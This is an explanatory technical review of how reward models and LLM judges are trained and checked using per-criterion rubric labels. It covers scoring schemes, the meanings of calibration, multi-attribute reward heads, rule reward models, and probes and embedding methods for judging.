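# Reward models and LLM judges trained from per-criterion labels: agreement with human graders and the diagnosis of model weaknesses by category

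## What is a per-criterion label, and how is it used?

A per-criterion label is a grader's mark for one answer on one stated requirement. For example, if a user asks a chatbot for hiking suggestions in a particular format, the grader marks separately whether the reply has enough hikes, puts them in the right order, and uses the requested header style, instead of giving the whole reply a single verdict. The grader can be a person or another language model. Developers train models on these marks, use them to compare automated graders with people, and sort them by category to find what a model does badly.

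### How language models learn from scores

A large language model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large body of text. It can then continue text but does not reliably answer questions. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, which continues the next-word training on prompts paired with good answers so that the model learns to answer (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

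Fine-tuning of this kind needs a finished answer to imitate, while reinforcement learning needs only a score. The model being trained, called the policy model, writes several answers to a prompt. Each answer receives a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. For a maths problem, a short program can supply the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one, but no such program exists for a travel plan or medical advice.

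A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. In the standard recipe, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher number. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the question, the answer and a developer's written grading instructions, then writes an assessment. The two overlap in practice, since a judge's assessment can itself serve as the reward.

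### One preference or many marks

A preference label such as "A is better than B" is quick to collect, but it leaves out the reason. A may have won because it was accurate, or because it was longer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dataset of graded answers from Nvidia, points out that reward models trained only on preferences can learn to reward length itself, because longer answers tend to be more helpful. These models' scores are also comparable only between answers to the same prompt. Adding ten to every score for one prompt would leave each preference unchanged, so a score of 7 on its own doesn't show how good an answer is.

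Per-criterion labels record each reason for a judgment separately. Seven met/not-met marks have 128 possible patterns, while a preference has two possible outcomes. If one reply to the hiking request has the wrong headers, another lists the hikes out of order, and both are otherwise faultless, the marks show which criterion each reply failed. A grader who had to choose between them would first have to decide whether headers matter more than order, and the preference label wouldn't record the reason for the choice.

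Per-criterion labels take more work than preferences because people have to write the requirements and apply each one. They also leave out any fault that no requirement mentions, whereas a grader giving a preference can take any fault into account.

### Criteria, rubrics and labels

Each requirement is a criterion, and the list of criteria is a rubric. Rubrics come from educational measurement, where they turn an implicit sense of quality into explicit standards that different graders can apply in the same way (Chen, Han and colleagues, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 2026). Shan and Shao, in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), write the rubric for a prompt *x* as a set of criteria, {*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ}. Each criterion can have a weight, a number that sets how much it counts.

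The hiking request is a real case. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, built a benchmark at Meta of more than 1,600 prompts that test whether models follow complicated instructions, and they print one expert's rubric together with the expert's marks for a model's reply. In shortened form:

| | Criterion | Mark | Expert's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five to eight hikes in the Ozarks | Met | There are eight |
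| 2 | Trail name as a bold, italic and underlined header | Not met | Bold only |
| 3 | One to three short paragraphs under each header | Met | Two per hike |
| 4 | Hikes in order from shortest to longest time | Met | Order correct |
| 5 | Duration at the end of each section | Met | Every hike has a time |
| 6 | Durations in the pattern "Xhrs Xmins" | Met | Format correct |
| 7 | Two trails from the previous reply replaced | Met | Different trails appear |

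Even this simple example leaves room for judgement. The fifth criterion requires the duration to be at the end of the section. The mark may well be right, but the expert's reason establishes only that a duration is present. The second criterion combines three requirements, so a header that is bold but neither italic nor underlined gets no credit.

These are met/not-met labels. Chen and colleagues call a rubric of such yes/no items atomic, and contrast it with an analytic rubric, which scores several dimensions separately, often by degree. A holistic rubric yields a single overall judgement and so has no per-criterion labels. Graded labels suit qualities that vary by degree. In HelpSteer2, at least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading toolkit, also allows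 criteria with unordered options, where the grader picks a category.

HelpSteer2 also differs from the hiking rubric in that its five qualities apply to every answer, whatever the prompt. A criterion this general is called an attribute. The criterion "Durations in the pattern Xhrs Xmins", by contrast, makes sense for only one conversation. Attributes only have to be written once and allow comparison across prompts, but they don't cover what a particular user asked for. Prompt-specific criteria do, but each prompt needs a new rubric. A high score on an attribute isn't necessarily good, either. A verbosity of 4 means the answer is long, and whether that is good depends on the request.

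The person or model that writes a rubric need not be the one that applies it. For the hiking reply, experts working through the data vendor Surge wrote the criteria and marked them, and Meta used marks of this kind to fine-tune a judge. To score models on the finished benchmark, He and colleagues used the human-written rubrics but had a language model, o3-mini, do the marking. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used models for both steps. One model, given a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and another graded against them.

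We call a judge's mark on one criterion a verdict, to distinguish it from the human label it is supposed to match. Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. The same seems likely to hold for marks on criteria. If so, adding more human graders will average out much of their error, while collecting more verdicts from the same judge will mostly repeat that judge's error.

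### From marks to a score

Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so the marks have to come together somehow. Gunjal and colleagues use a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c*ⱼ is the label on criterion *j* (1 for met, 0 for not met) and *w*ⱼ is its weight. Dividing by the total weight gives the scores for every prompt the same range. Otherwise, a reply that met all 20 criteria in one rubric would earn 20 points, while a perfect hiking reply would earn only 7. Graded labels can be used after rescaling, so a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 becomes 0.75. The formula also covers the maths problem with a known answer, which can be treated as a rubric with a single criterion.

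With equal weights, the hiking reply scores 6/7, or 0.86. If the header criterion weighs three times as much as each of the others, the total weight rises to 9 and the score falls to 6/9, or 0.67. He et al. also consider an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 only when the answer meets every criterion. The hiking reply then gets 0, the same as a reply that meets no criteria. Their hybrid reward averages the all-or-nothing reward and the fraction of criteria met, which gives 0.43. Gunjal et al. set weights by category, with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. If the header criterion is optional and the rest are essential, the score is 6/6.3, or 0.95.

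Different scoring schemes have turned the same marks into scores from 0 to 0.95, and each scheme is defensible for some purpose. A user who pastes replies straight into a template can't use a reply that meets only six of the seven criteria, while a user who just wants a walk would hardly notice the headers. The wording of the rubric also affects the score. If the header criterion is split into separate criteria for bold, italic and underlined, the same reply meets seven of nine criteria and scores 0.78 at equal weights.

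Criteria with negative weights can inflate the score under the plain formula. Suppose the rubric gains an eighth criterion, "invents a trail that does not exist", with a weight of −1, and the reply invents nothing. The formula now divides 6 points by a total weight of 7 − 1 = 6 and returns a perfect 1.0, even though the reply's headers are wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch avoid this by dividing by the positive weights only and clipping the score to between 0 and 1. The reply then still scores 0.86, and would score 5/7, or 0.71, if it invented a trail. Gunjal and colleagues avoid the problem by phrasing pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so that an answer earns credit for avoiding them.

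A grader may also be unable to tell whether a criterion is met. Autorubric lets the judge abstain on the fourth criterion if it has no way to check the average hiking times. Leaving that criterion out gives a score of 5/6, or 0.83, while counting it as not met gives 0.71.

Gunjal and colleagues also test a looser method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. This method doesn't require anyone to choose numerical weights, but it hides how the judge weighs the criteria and leaves no separate verdicts to inspect.

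### Training, checking and diagnosis

Developers can train a reward model or a judge on human per-criterion labels, and can then use its grades as the reward for training a policy model.

To check a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels for the same answers and criteria. The judge's human agreement is how closely the two match. Researchers usually measure it with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches due to chance, or F1, which accounts for both false passes and missed passes. Comparing each criterion separately can show that a judge is accurate on paragraph counts but not on tone, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

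To diagnose a model's weaknesses, developers average the marks over many answers within a category. AdvancedIF sorts its prompts into complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and system prompts, which are standing instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. Criteria can also be grouped into categories, such as formatting. A few hundred failures like the header in the hiking reply might be evidence of a general weakness in formatting, provided the judge marked them correctly, but that one failure is not.

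### Three meanings of "calibration"

Anyone who relies on a judge will want it calibrated, and the literature uses that word for at least three things.

In its loosest sense, "calibration" means checking a judge's verdicts against human ones. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) uses the term this way for its judge, which decides whether a proposed merge of two conflicting edits to a program is acceptable. On 292 cases with human labels, the judge accepted nothing that people had rejected, but it accepted only 64.6% of what people had accepted. Its pass rates are therefore best read as lower bounds. This procedure measures agreement with humans without changing the judge. Other work called calibration tries to improve that agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch first show the judge a few correctly graded examples. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025)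 trains a small network to predict how each human grader would rate a text from a model's answers to rubric questions.

In a second sense, calibration means adjusting a judge's scores to fit the human scale. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, imagine a worker who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 9, where 7 or more counts as acceptable. A judge rates the same five 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is the same, but the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. The judge's offset, its average minus the human average, is −4, so adding 4 to each of its scores would make them match the worker's. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) use the term in this sense in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, where they stretch and shift a judge's scores to fit the human range while keeping their order.

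Probability calibration, the strictest of these notions, applies to a judge that attaches a probability to each verdict. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) states the condition as ℙ(*z* = 1 | *p̂* = *p*) ≈ *p*, which means that the statement should hold in about a fraction *p* of the cases where the judge gives probability *p*. The usual test, which *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes, groups predictions into bins and compares the average probability in each bin with how often the judge was right.

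*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example from a judge that compares pairs of answers, where the gap between predicted and actual win rates depended on how the prediction was obtained. When the judge stated a probability of 0.8 or more that answer A would win, those probabilities averaged 0.88, and A won 76% of the time. When the probabilities came instead from the judge's internal odds for its next word, the corresponding figures were 0.98 and 61%.

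A judge can have perfect probability calibration and still be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. If 60% of all criteria are met, for example, a judge that answers "0.6" every time is perfectly calibrated. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) accordingly treats probability calibration and closeness to human ratings as separate goals, each with its own measure.

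## How does a reward model learn from per-criterion labels?

A reward model that learns only from preferences returns one number per answer. To learn from per-criterion labels, a model needs a way to score each criterion separately. Nvidia's HelpSteer reward models (2023 and 2024) have several outputs, one per attribute. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (2022) used a reward model with a single output and included the criterion, written as a rule, in the input text, so the same conversation got a different number for each rule. Most newer systems still follow one of these two designs, though many of the details have changed.

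### One output per attribute

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) created *HelpSteer* to record the reasons that preference labels leave out. About 200 people rated answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes: correctness (all the relevant facts and no errors), coherence (consistency and clarity), complexity (the expertise needed to write the answer), verbosity (the amount of detail) and overall helpfulness. They rated four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts, and 37,120 rated answers passed the quality checks.

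Rating answers one at a time also takes less work than comparing every pair. For ten answers to a prompt, graders complete ten sets of ratings instead of 45 comparisons.

A language model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and its final layer uses that list to predict the next word. The reward model keeps the hidden state *h* at the end of the answer but replaces the final layer with a small linear layer, called a head, that has five outputs. The predicted rating for attribute *k* is a weighted sum of the entries in *h*:

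$$\hat r_k = w_k \cdot h(x, y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *w*ₖ is the list of weights for that attribute. In Nvidia's largest version, *h* has 18,432 entries, so five outputs need only about 92,000 weights in a model with 340 billion.

Training makes the predictions approach the human ratings *r*ₖ by reducing the squared error, averaged over all the rated answers:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (\hat r_k - r_k)^2$$

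If people rate an answer 3, 4, 4, 1 and 1 on the five attributes and the model predicts 3.5, 3, 4, 1 and 2, the squared error is 0.25 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2.25. Because the differences are squared, missing one rating by two points adds as much to the error as missing four ratings by one point each.

Later systems have adapted this loss to other kinds of labels. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which produces its scores by removing noise step by step, leaves unrated attributes out of the sum, so one model can learn from several datasets that cover different attributes. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which grades research questions, treats each human label as a category instead of a point on a scale. It keeps the language model fixed and trains a separate small head for each objective to give the human's label a high probability. Treating labels as categories avoids squared error's assumption that the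 step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

The quality of the ratings seems to matter more than their number. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had each rater score two answers to the same prompt in succession, kept the three ratings that agreed most, and discarded about half of all annotations. That left 21,362 rated answers, far fewer than in HelpSteer. They then trained Llama 3 70B separately on each dataset and tested both versions on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The version trained on HelpSteer scored the better answer higher 66.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the version trained on HelpSteer2. Better ratings don't explain the whole gain, since HelpSteer2 also has more conversational prompts and answers from stronger models.

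Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the same five-output head on a much larger model. The model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest score at the time. Nvidia found that models trained to predict ratings were better than models trained on pairs at separating real helpfulness from length and at capturing fine differences between similar answers.

### From five numbers to one reward

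The simplest way to combine the five outputs into a reward is a weighted sum. Wang and colleagues published the weights for their 70B model. In the invented example below, someone asks how a heat pump works and gets two answers. The short answer is plain and complete. The long one uses more advanced language but leaves out a detail, so its correctness score is 3 instead of 4.

| Attribute | Weight | Short answer: rating | Contribution | Long answer: rating | Contribution |
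|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 3 | 1.95 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 3.20 | 3 | 2.40 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 1.80 | 4 | 1.80 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 3 | 1.65 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 1 | −0.40 | 4 | −1.60 |
| **Total** | | | **7.10** | | **6.20** |

Without the verbosity row, the long answer would win by 7.80 to 7.50, because its advanced language adds more to its score than the missing detail takes away. The negative weight on verbosity reverses this result, but it would also penalize a long answer to someone who had asked for a thorough explanation.

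Wang and colleagues found these weights by searching for the combination that worked best, apparently on RewardBench itself, so the 88.8% is probably a little high. When they used the reward model to train a policy model, they dropped complexity and verbosity and kept the other three weights. The short answer still scores higher under that reward, 6.95 to 6.15.

One argument for predicting verbosity separately is that it lets the model tell length apart from quality. This is plausible, but nothing in the squared error enforces it. If raters tend to give longer answers higher helpfulness ratings, the helpfulness output will learn to do the same. HelpSteer2 may have avoided the problem mainly through its data. The correlation between human ratings of verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in HelpSteer and only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, which left the model little length bias to learn.

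*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) scores every answer on five standard dimensions and uses their plain average as the reward, rather than tuning a weight for each. This makes the reward easy to explain, but it treats every dimension as equally important for every prompt.

### The rule as part of the input

The chatbot Sparrow had to follow 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, collected labels for one rule at a time. A participant read a rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then marked whether it had. A typical conversation therefore had a label for only one rule, so in a network with one output per rule, it would have trained only one output.

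Their rule reward model is a language model that reads the conversation together with one rule and answers whether the chatbot broke that rule. Training raises the probability of the word "Yes" or "No", whichever matches the human label:

$$L = -\log p(a \mid x, c)$$

Here *x* is the conversation, *c* is the rule and *a* is the human's answer. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.22 when the human said yes and 1.61 when the human said no. After training, the probability of "Yes" estimates how likely it is that the chatbot broke the rule at some point in the conversation.

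One network can check many rules because it reads each rule as part of its input. The same weights process every rule, so examples of threats can also help the model recognise insults. Developers can add a rule by writing a sentence, without adding an output layer, but they still have to test whether the model applies it correctly. The model can also reuse most of its work on a conversation from one rule to the next, so checking 23 rules takes much less computation than running 23 separate models.

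A shared network still needs examples of each rule. Sparrow stayed vulnerable on several rules, including those against stereotypes and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data for some rules in order to protect participants' well-being, and they suggest that this shortage was one cause.

They also tested whether specific rules work better than a general notion of harm. They had two people rate each of 538 conversations against the rules, then trained two classifiers on 70% of the conversations. One was a rule reward model, which they ran once per rule, keeping the highest probability of a violation. The other learned only whether a conversation broke any rule. The rule reward model reached an AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random rule-breaking conversation above a random harmless one, of 0.85, and the general classifier reached 0.77. With half the training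 data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69.

This is good evidence that per-rule labels reduce the amount of training data needed, but the rule reward model also answered in words, while the general classifier used a new linear head. A language model may need fewer examples to learn a task posed in words. The test set was also small, at roughly 160 conversations. Still, the human labels also support per-rule labels. Raters' Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general.

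The 23 probabilities then have to be combined into one reward. For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues averaged the rule scores and added the result to a score for human preference, after putting both on a common scale. Averaging can hide a violation. If the chatbot has a 0.95 probability of having followed each of 22 rules and only 0.05 for the last, the average is 0.91, only slightly below the 0.95 of a reply with no apparent violation. To choose among several candidate replies, they used the geometric mean, the 23rd root of the product of the probabilities, which falls further in this example, to 0.84.

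Current LLM judges also take the criterion as text, and many write out their reasoning before the verdict.

### Learning from preferences as well

The usual way to learn from preferences, which are much easier to collect than ratings, is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

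$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores are comparable only within one prompt.

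Turning ratings into preferences also discards information. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 yields the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Their reward model, ArmoRM, learns from ratings in eight datasets to score answers on 19 attributes, and learns from preferences how to weigh those scores.

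One method starts with an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preferences, keeps its parameters fixed, and trains only a linear head for 19 attributes. A small network called a gate then takes the hidden state for the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The gate is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, so it learns to output the weights that best predict people's choices.

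The gate lets the weight of each attribute depend on the prompt. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. For a question about explosives, the gate might give safety a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, for a reward of 0.41. For a maths question, it might give safety 0.05 and helpfulness 0.95, and the same scores would produce a reward of 0.87. Because the gate's only input is the prompt, a policy model can't change the weights through the wording of its answer.

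Nvidia gave verbosity a negative weight, but ArmoRM's gate can't, so the ArmoRM team adjusts the attribute scores to stop the model from rewarding length. Most of the 19 attributes correlated strongly with verbosity. The team subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the average effect of length on that dataset, but length could still earn reward on other kinds of prompts.

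ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 on a version of RewardBench that includes a fifth category at half weight. The preference-trained model it was built on scored 83.6, and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model scored 89.3. These are scores for whole systems, so they don't show how much of ArmoRM's gain over the preference-trained model came from the gate and how much from the extra training data.

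ArmoRM learns from ratings and preferences in separate stages. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both at once. Their model, SMORM, has two heads on the same language model, a single-output head for preferences and a multi-output head for attributes. Its loss is the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss and the squared error. The preference and rating datasets don't have to contain the same prompts or answers.

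They argue that each kind of data improves the shared hidden state for the other. Predicting attributes forces it to encode several qualities, which should make the preference score harder to earn with a single trick such as length. The more plentiful preference data, in turn, helps to separate good answers from bad ones when there are few ratings. They trained each head alone and then both together, using 40,000 preference pairs and HelpSteer2:

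| Language model | Score tested | RewardBench, trained alone | RewardBench, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Preference score | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B | Average of attributes | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Average of attributes | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The 7B version with a gate like ArmoRM's scored 89.0, compared with 88.8 for Nvidia's 70B model and 92.0 for the 340B one. Its 0.2-point lead over the 70B model is too small to mean much, but matching a model ten times the size is an achievement. When Zhang and colleagues used a different attribute dataset, rated by GPT-4, joint training raised Mistral's overall score from 76.3 to 80.7 but lowered its score on difficult chat comparisons from 65.1 to 61.0.

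The theory behind SMORM is weaker than these results. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if preferred answers also tend to have higher attribute ratings, an answer's average attribute score is at least *c* times its preference score minus a constant *ε*. They conclude that the preference score can guide decisions about attributes, but a minimum doesn't guarantee that two answers rank the same way on both scores. If *c* and *ε* are both 1, for example, two answers with preference scores of 2 and 1 must have average attribute scores of at least 1 and 0. The actual averages could then be 1.2 and 3, which reverses the order.

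*Pragma-VL* (2026), which tries to balance safety and helpfulness in models that read images, also provides some evidence from training policy models with three different reward models. Training against a reward model with a single head left the policy model far worse than before. A sequential version, which learns attribute scores and then freezes them while a small network learns to combine them, brought only marginal improvements. The paper's proposed parallel multi-objective version did better than both.

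### Does the network represent the attributes separately?

RewardBench tests only which of two answers a reward model scores higher overall, so SMORM's higher averages don't show that its correctness output agrees better with human ratings of correctness.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied dimensions of preference separately. They froze a range of existing reward models and trained a small linear classifier, called a probe, on each model's hidden state. If a probe can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, for example, the hidden state must contain information about correctness. They tested harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes, with roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples for each. The easier version of the test has two labels per dimension, and the harder one has three.

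No reward model ranked high on every dimension. On the easier test, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 90.9% for harmlessness, while RM-Gemma-2B scored 54.5%, little better than chance. On correctness, RM-Gemma-2B was slightly ahead, with 74.5% against 72.6%. Huo and colleagues suggest that the preference data may cover some dimensions better than others, or that current training methods may not balance them well.

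Some of the high scores are probably weak evidence of what the reward models learned. Five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and several scored 82.2% on verbosity. A probe that always gave the more common label would produce these ties, since its accuracy would be the same whatever the reward model had learned. RM-Gemma-2B shares its 74.5% on correctness with another model, so its lead there may have the same explanation. The harmlessness scores vary much more and are better evidence of real differences between the models.

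Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models of their own, using two language models and five amounts of preference data, and trained a policy model against each. For every dimension, the probe's accuracy and the policy model's win rate correlated above 0.8, so probing may help predict which reward model will work well in training. However, more data and a larger language model could improve both accuracy and win rate, even if the separate dimensions played no special role.

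*reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for looking inside reward models, compares ArmoRM with Skywork, which outputs a single score. It measures how far through the layers each model gets before half of the final score gap between two answers appears. In Skywork, this point came about 90% of the way through for every dimension. In ArmoRM, it came earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's many objectives and its gate, though the two models also had different training data.

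Finding an attribute in the hidden state doesn't show that the reward depends on it. For example, the network predicts verbosity, but the three-attribute reward that Nvidia used to train its policy model gives that prediction no weight.

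## How is a judge trained to give a verdict on each criterion?

An ordinary language model can check an answer against a rubric without being trained for the task, but its verdicts may differ from those of experts. Training it on labelled examples can bring its verdicts closer to theirs. The benchmark that contains the hiking rubric was built by He and colleagues, who trained a judge in this way and then used it as the reward for a policy model.

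### Learning from experts' marks

For each criterion, the experts wrote an entry that gives the reason before the mark, as in the hiking example. The judge began as Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's own models. It reads the conversation, the answer and the whole rubric in one prompt, and returns an entry for each criterion.

Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 prompts, the judge learned to reproduce the experts' entries word by word. This shows it how experts reason, but every word of an entry counts towards the loss, and the verdict is only one of those words. The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts. The judge wrote its own reasons and verdicts, and its reward was the share of verdicts that matched the expert's:

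$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[v_j = z_j]$$

Here *K* is the number of criteria, *v*ⱼ is the judge's verdict on criterion *j* and *z*ⱼ is the expert's label. The expert passed the hiking reply on six of its seven criteria and failed it on its headers. A judge that also fails the headers but wrongly fails the paragraph count gets a reward of 6/7, or 0.86, the same as a judge that passes everything. A correct verdict gets full credit even if the judge's reason for it is wrong.

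He and colleagues tested the judge on expert labels held back from training. Its F1 score was 0.515 before training, 0.656 after fine-tuning and 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model with no training on these labels, scored 0.723.

The same model gained more than 0.2, which is good evidence that training on experts' marks works. The evidence for reinforcement learning in particular is weaker, because the second stage added more prompts as well as changing the method, and He and colleagues don't report what fine-tuning on the larger set would have achieved.

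The near tie with o3-mini is harder to interpret. The test labels came from the same collection as the training labels, so the trained judge could have learned these experts' habits, such as how strictly to read "brief paragraphs". o3-mini might well do better than the trained judge on rubrics from another source. He and colleagues don't report how closely two experts agree on these criteria. A judge at 0.73 would be almost as good as a person if two experts matched each other at 0.75, but it would be making many avoidable mistakes if they matched at 0.95.

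o3-mini is also now an old model to compare against. *Rubricon* (2026) compared four prompted judges with experts on more than 3,400 pairs of an answer and a criterion, and GPT-5 mini did best. Its verdicts agreed across eight runs on 97.2% of criteria, though that measures consistency rather than accuracy. One wording of the prompt generally produced closer agreement with the experts than another, so some of Maverick's low starting score may come from its prompt.

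A judge can also evaluate the criteria one at a time instead of all together. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark with 3,486 criterion-level test cases, found that doing this and writing out the reasoning each made judges more accurate. Both usually take more computation.

### Reading a verdict without waiting for text

The extra computation adds up when a judge has to mark thousands of answers during training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters could mark answers with less computation. They gave each model one criterion at a time and compared three ways of getting a verdict.

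The most familiar way is to have the model write its verdict, in this case a 1 or a 0. Alternatively, the prompt can stop just before the answer, and the judge's probabilities for the next word then supply the verdict:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.1, with the rest spread over other words, *p* is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The model doesn't have to generate any text, and the result is a probability instead of a yes or no.

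The third way is a probe, like those that Huo and colleagues used to study reward models. It doesn't use the model's words at all, only the hidden state *h* at the end of the prompt:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training changes only the weights *w* and the constant *b*.

Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o's verdicts as the labels for both training and testing. One of their two datasets has 1,500 science questions, each with two answers and a rubric of 6 to 11 criteria. The results below are macro-F1 scores on 300 held-out questions. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for met criteria and the F1 for unmet criteria.

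| Model size | Written verdict | Probability of "Yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

A probe on the smallest model matches GPT-4o better than the 8B model's written verdicts do. Small models' hidden states seem to contain information, missing from their written verdicts, about whether an answer meets a criterion.

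The 1.7B model's written verdicts were far too lenient, with 33.7% false passes and only 4.2% false failures. In one case, the written verdict passed an answer that named hydrogen fusion as the source of a star's energy but left out the conversion of mass into energy, which the criterion required. The probe correctly failed that answer, but it also makes mistakes. It failed another answer on the form of a wavefunction, even though the answer had stated that form explicitly.

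Part of the gap comes from training, because the probe learned from labels for 1,000 questions and the other two methods saw none. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7B model on the same labels, its written verdicts improved from 0.443 to 0.708, still well below the probe. On their other dataset, PointRubric, which has six criteria per question, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts reached 90.2% weighted accuracy, compared with 87.5% for the probe. The fine-tuning taught the model to mark a whole rubric at once, but the test gave it one criterion at a time, and this mismatch may have lowered its scores on both datasets.

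The probability method had a different disadvantage, because Xie and colleagues left its cutoff for "Yes" at 0.5 but tuned the probe's cutoff between met and not met. If a model is biased towards "Yes", a higher cutoff could recover some of the lost accuracy.

The probe needs little training data and runs quickly. On the 1.7B model, it scored 0.805 after training on only 100 questions, compared with 0.834 after training on 1,000. It took 31 seconds to mark 50 answers on a total of 385 criteria, while the 8B model took 492 seconds to write its verdicts. The probe was faster partly because of the method and partly because the 8B model is nearly five times as large.

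The probe agreed with GPT-4o less often on answers from unfamiliar models. When Xie and colleagues added answers by Mistral and OLMo models to the science test, agreement fell from 84.3% of criteria to 74.6%. Half of the enlarged test consists of the original answers, so agreement on the new ones must have been about 65%. Agreement fell by about as much for the untrained model's written verdicts, which suggests that the new answers were harder to judge in general, not just for the probe.

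### Comparing an answer with every level

Some rubrics describe several levels of quality at length, and a prompted judge has to read all of those descriptions again for every answer. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, avoid this with an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. RubriX makes one embedding of the conversation, answer and criterion together, and a separate one of each level's description. The probability of level *k* depends on how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction:

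$$p_k = \frac{e^{100\cos(f,\, g_k)}}{\sum_j e^{100\cos(f,\, g_j)}}$$

Here *f* is the embedding of the answer and its context, and *g*ₖ is the embedding of level *k*. The factor of 100 magnifies small differences, so that, for example, cosines of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.51 for three levels become probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24%.

Training raises the probability the model assigns to the correct level and adds a penalty that grows as the model's prediction gets further from that level. If the correct level is 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, the penalty is 0.25 when the model is certain of level 2 and 1 when it is certain of level 5.

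Paramasivam and Rajkumar trained RubriX on 34,261 examples covering 2,284 criteria. They used at most 25 examples per criterion from public datasets, so that a few heavily labelled criteria wouldn't dominate, and added 8,039 examples that they generated with a language model. Training adjusted 62.5 million parameters around Qwen3-8B and took 2.8 hours on one H100 GPU.

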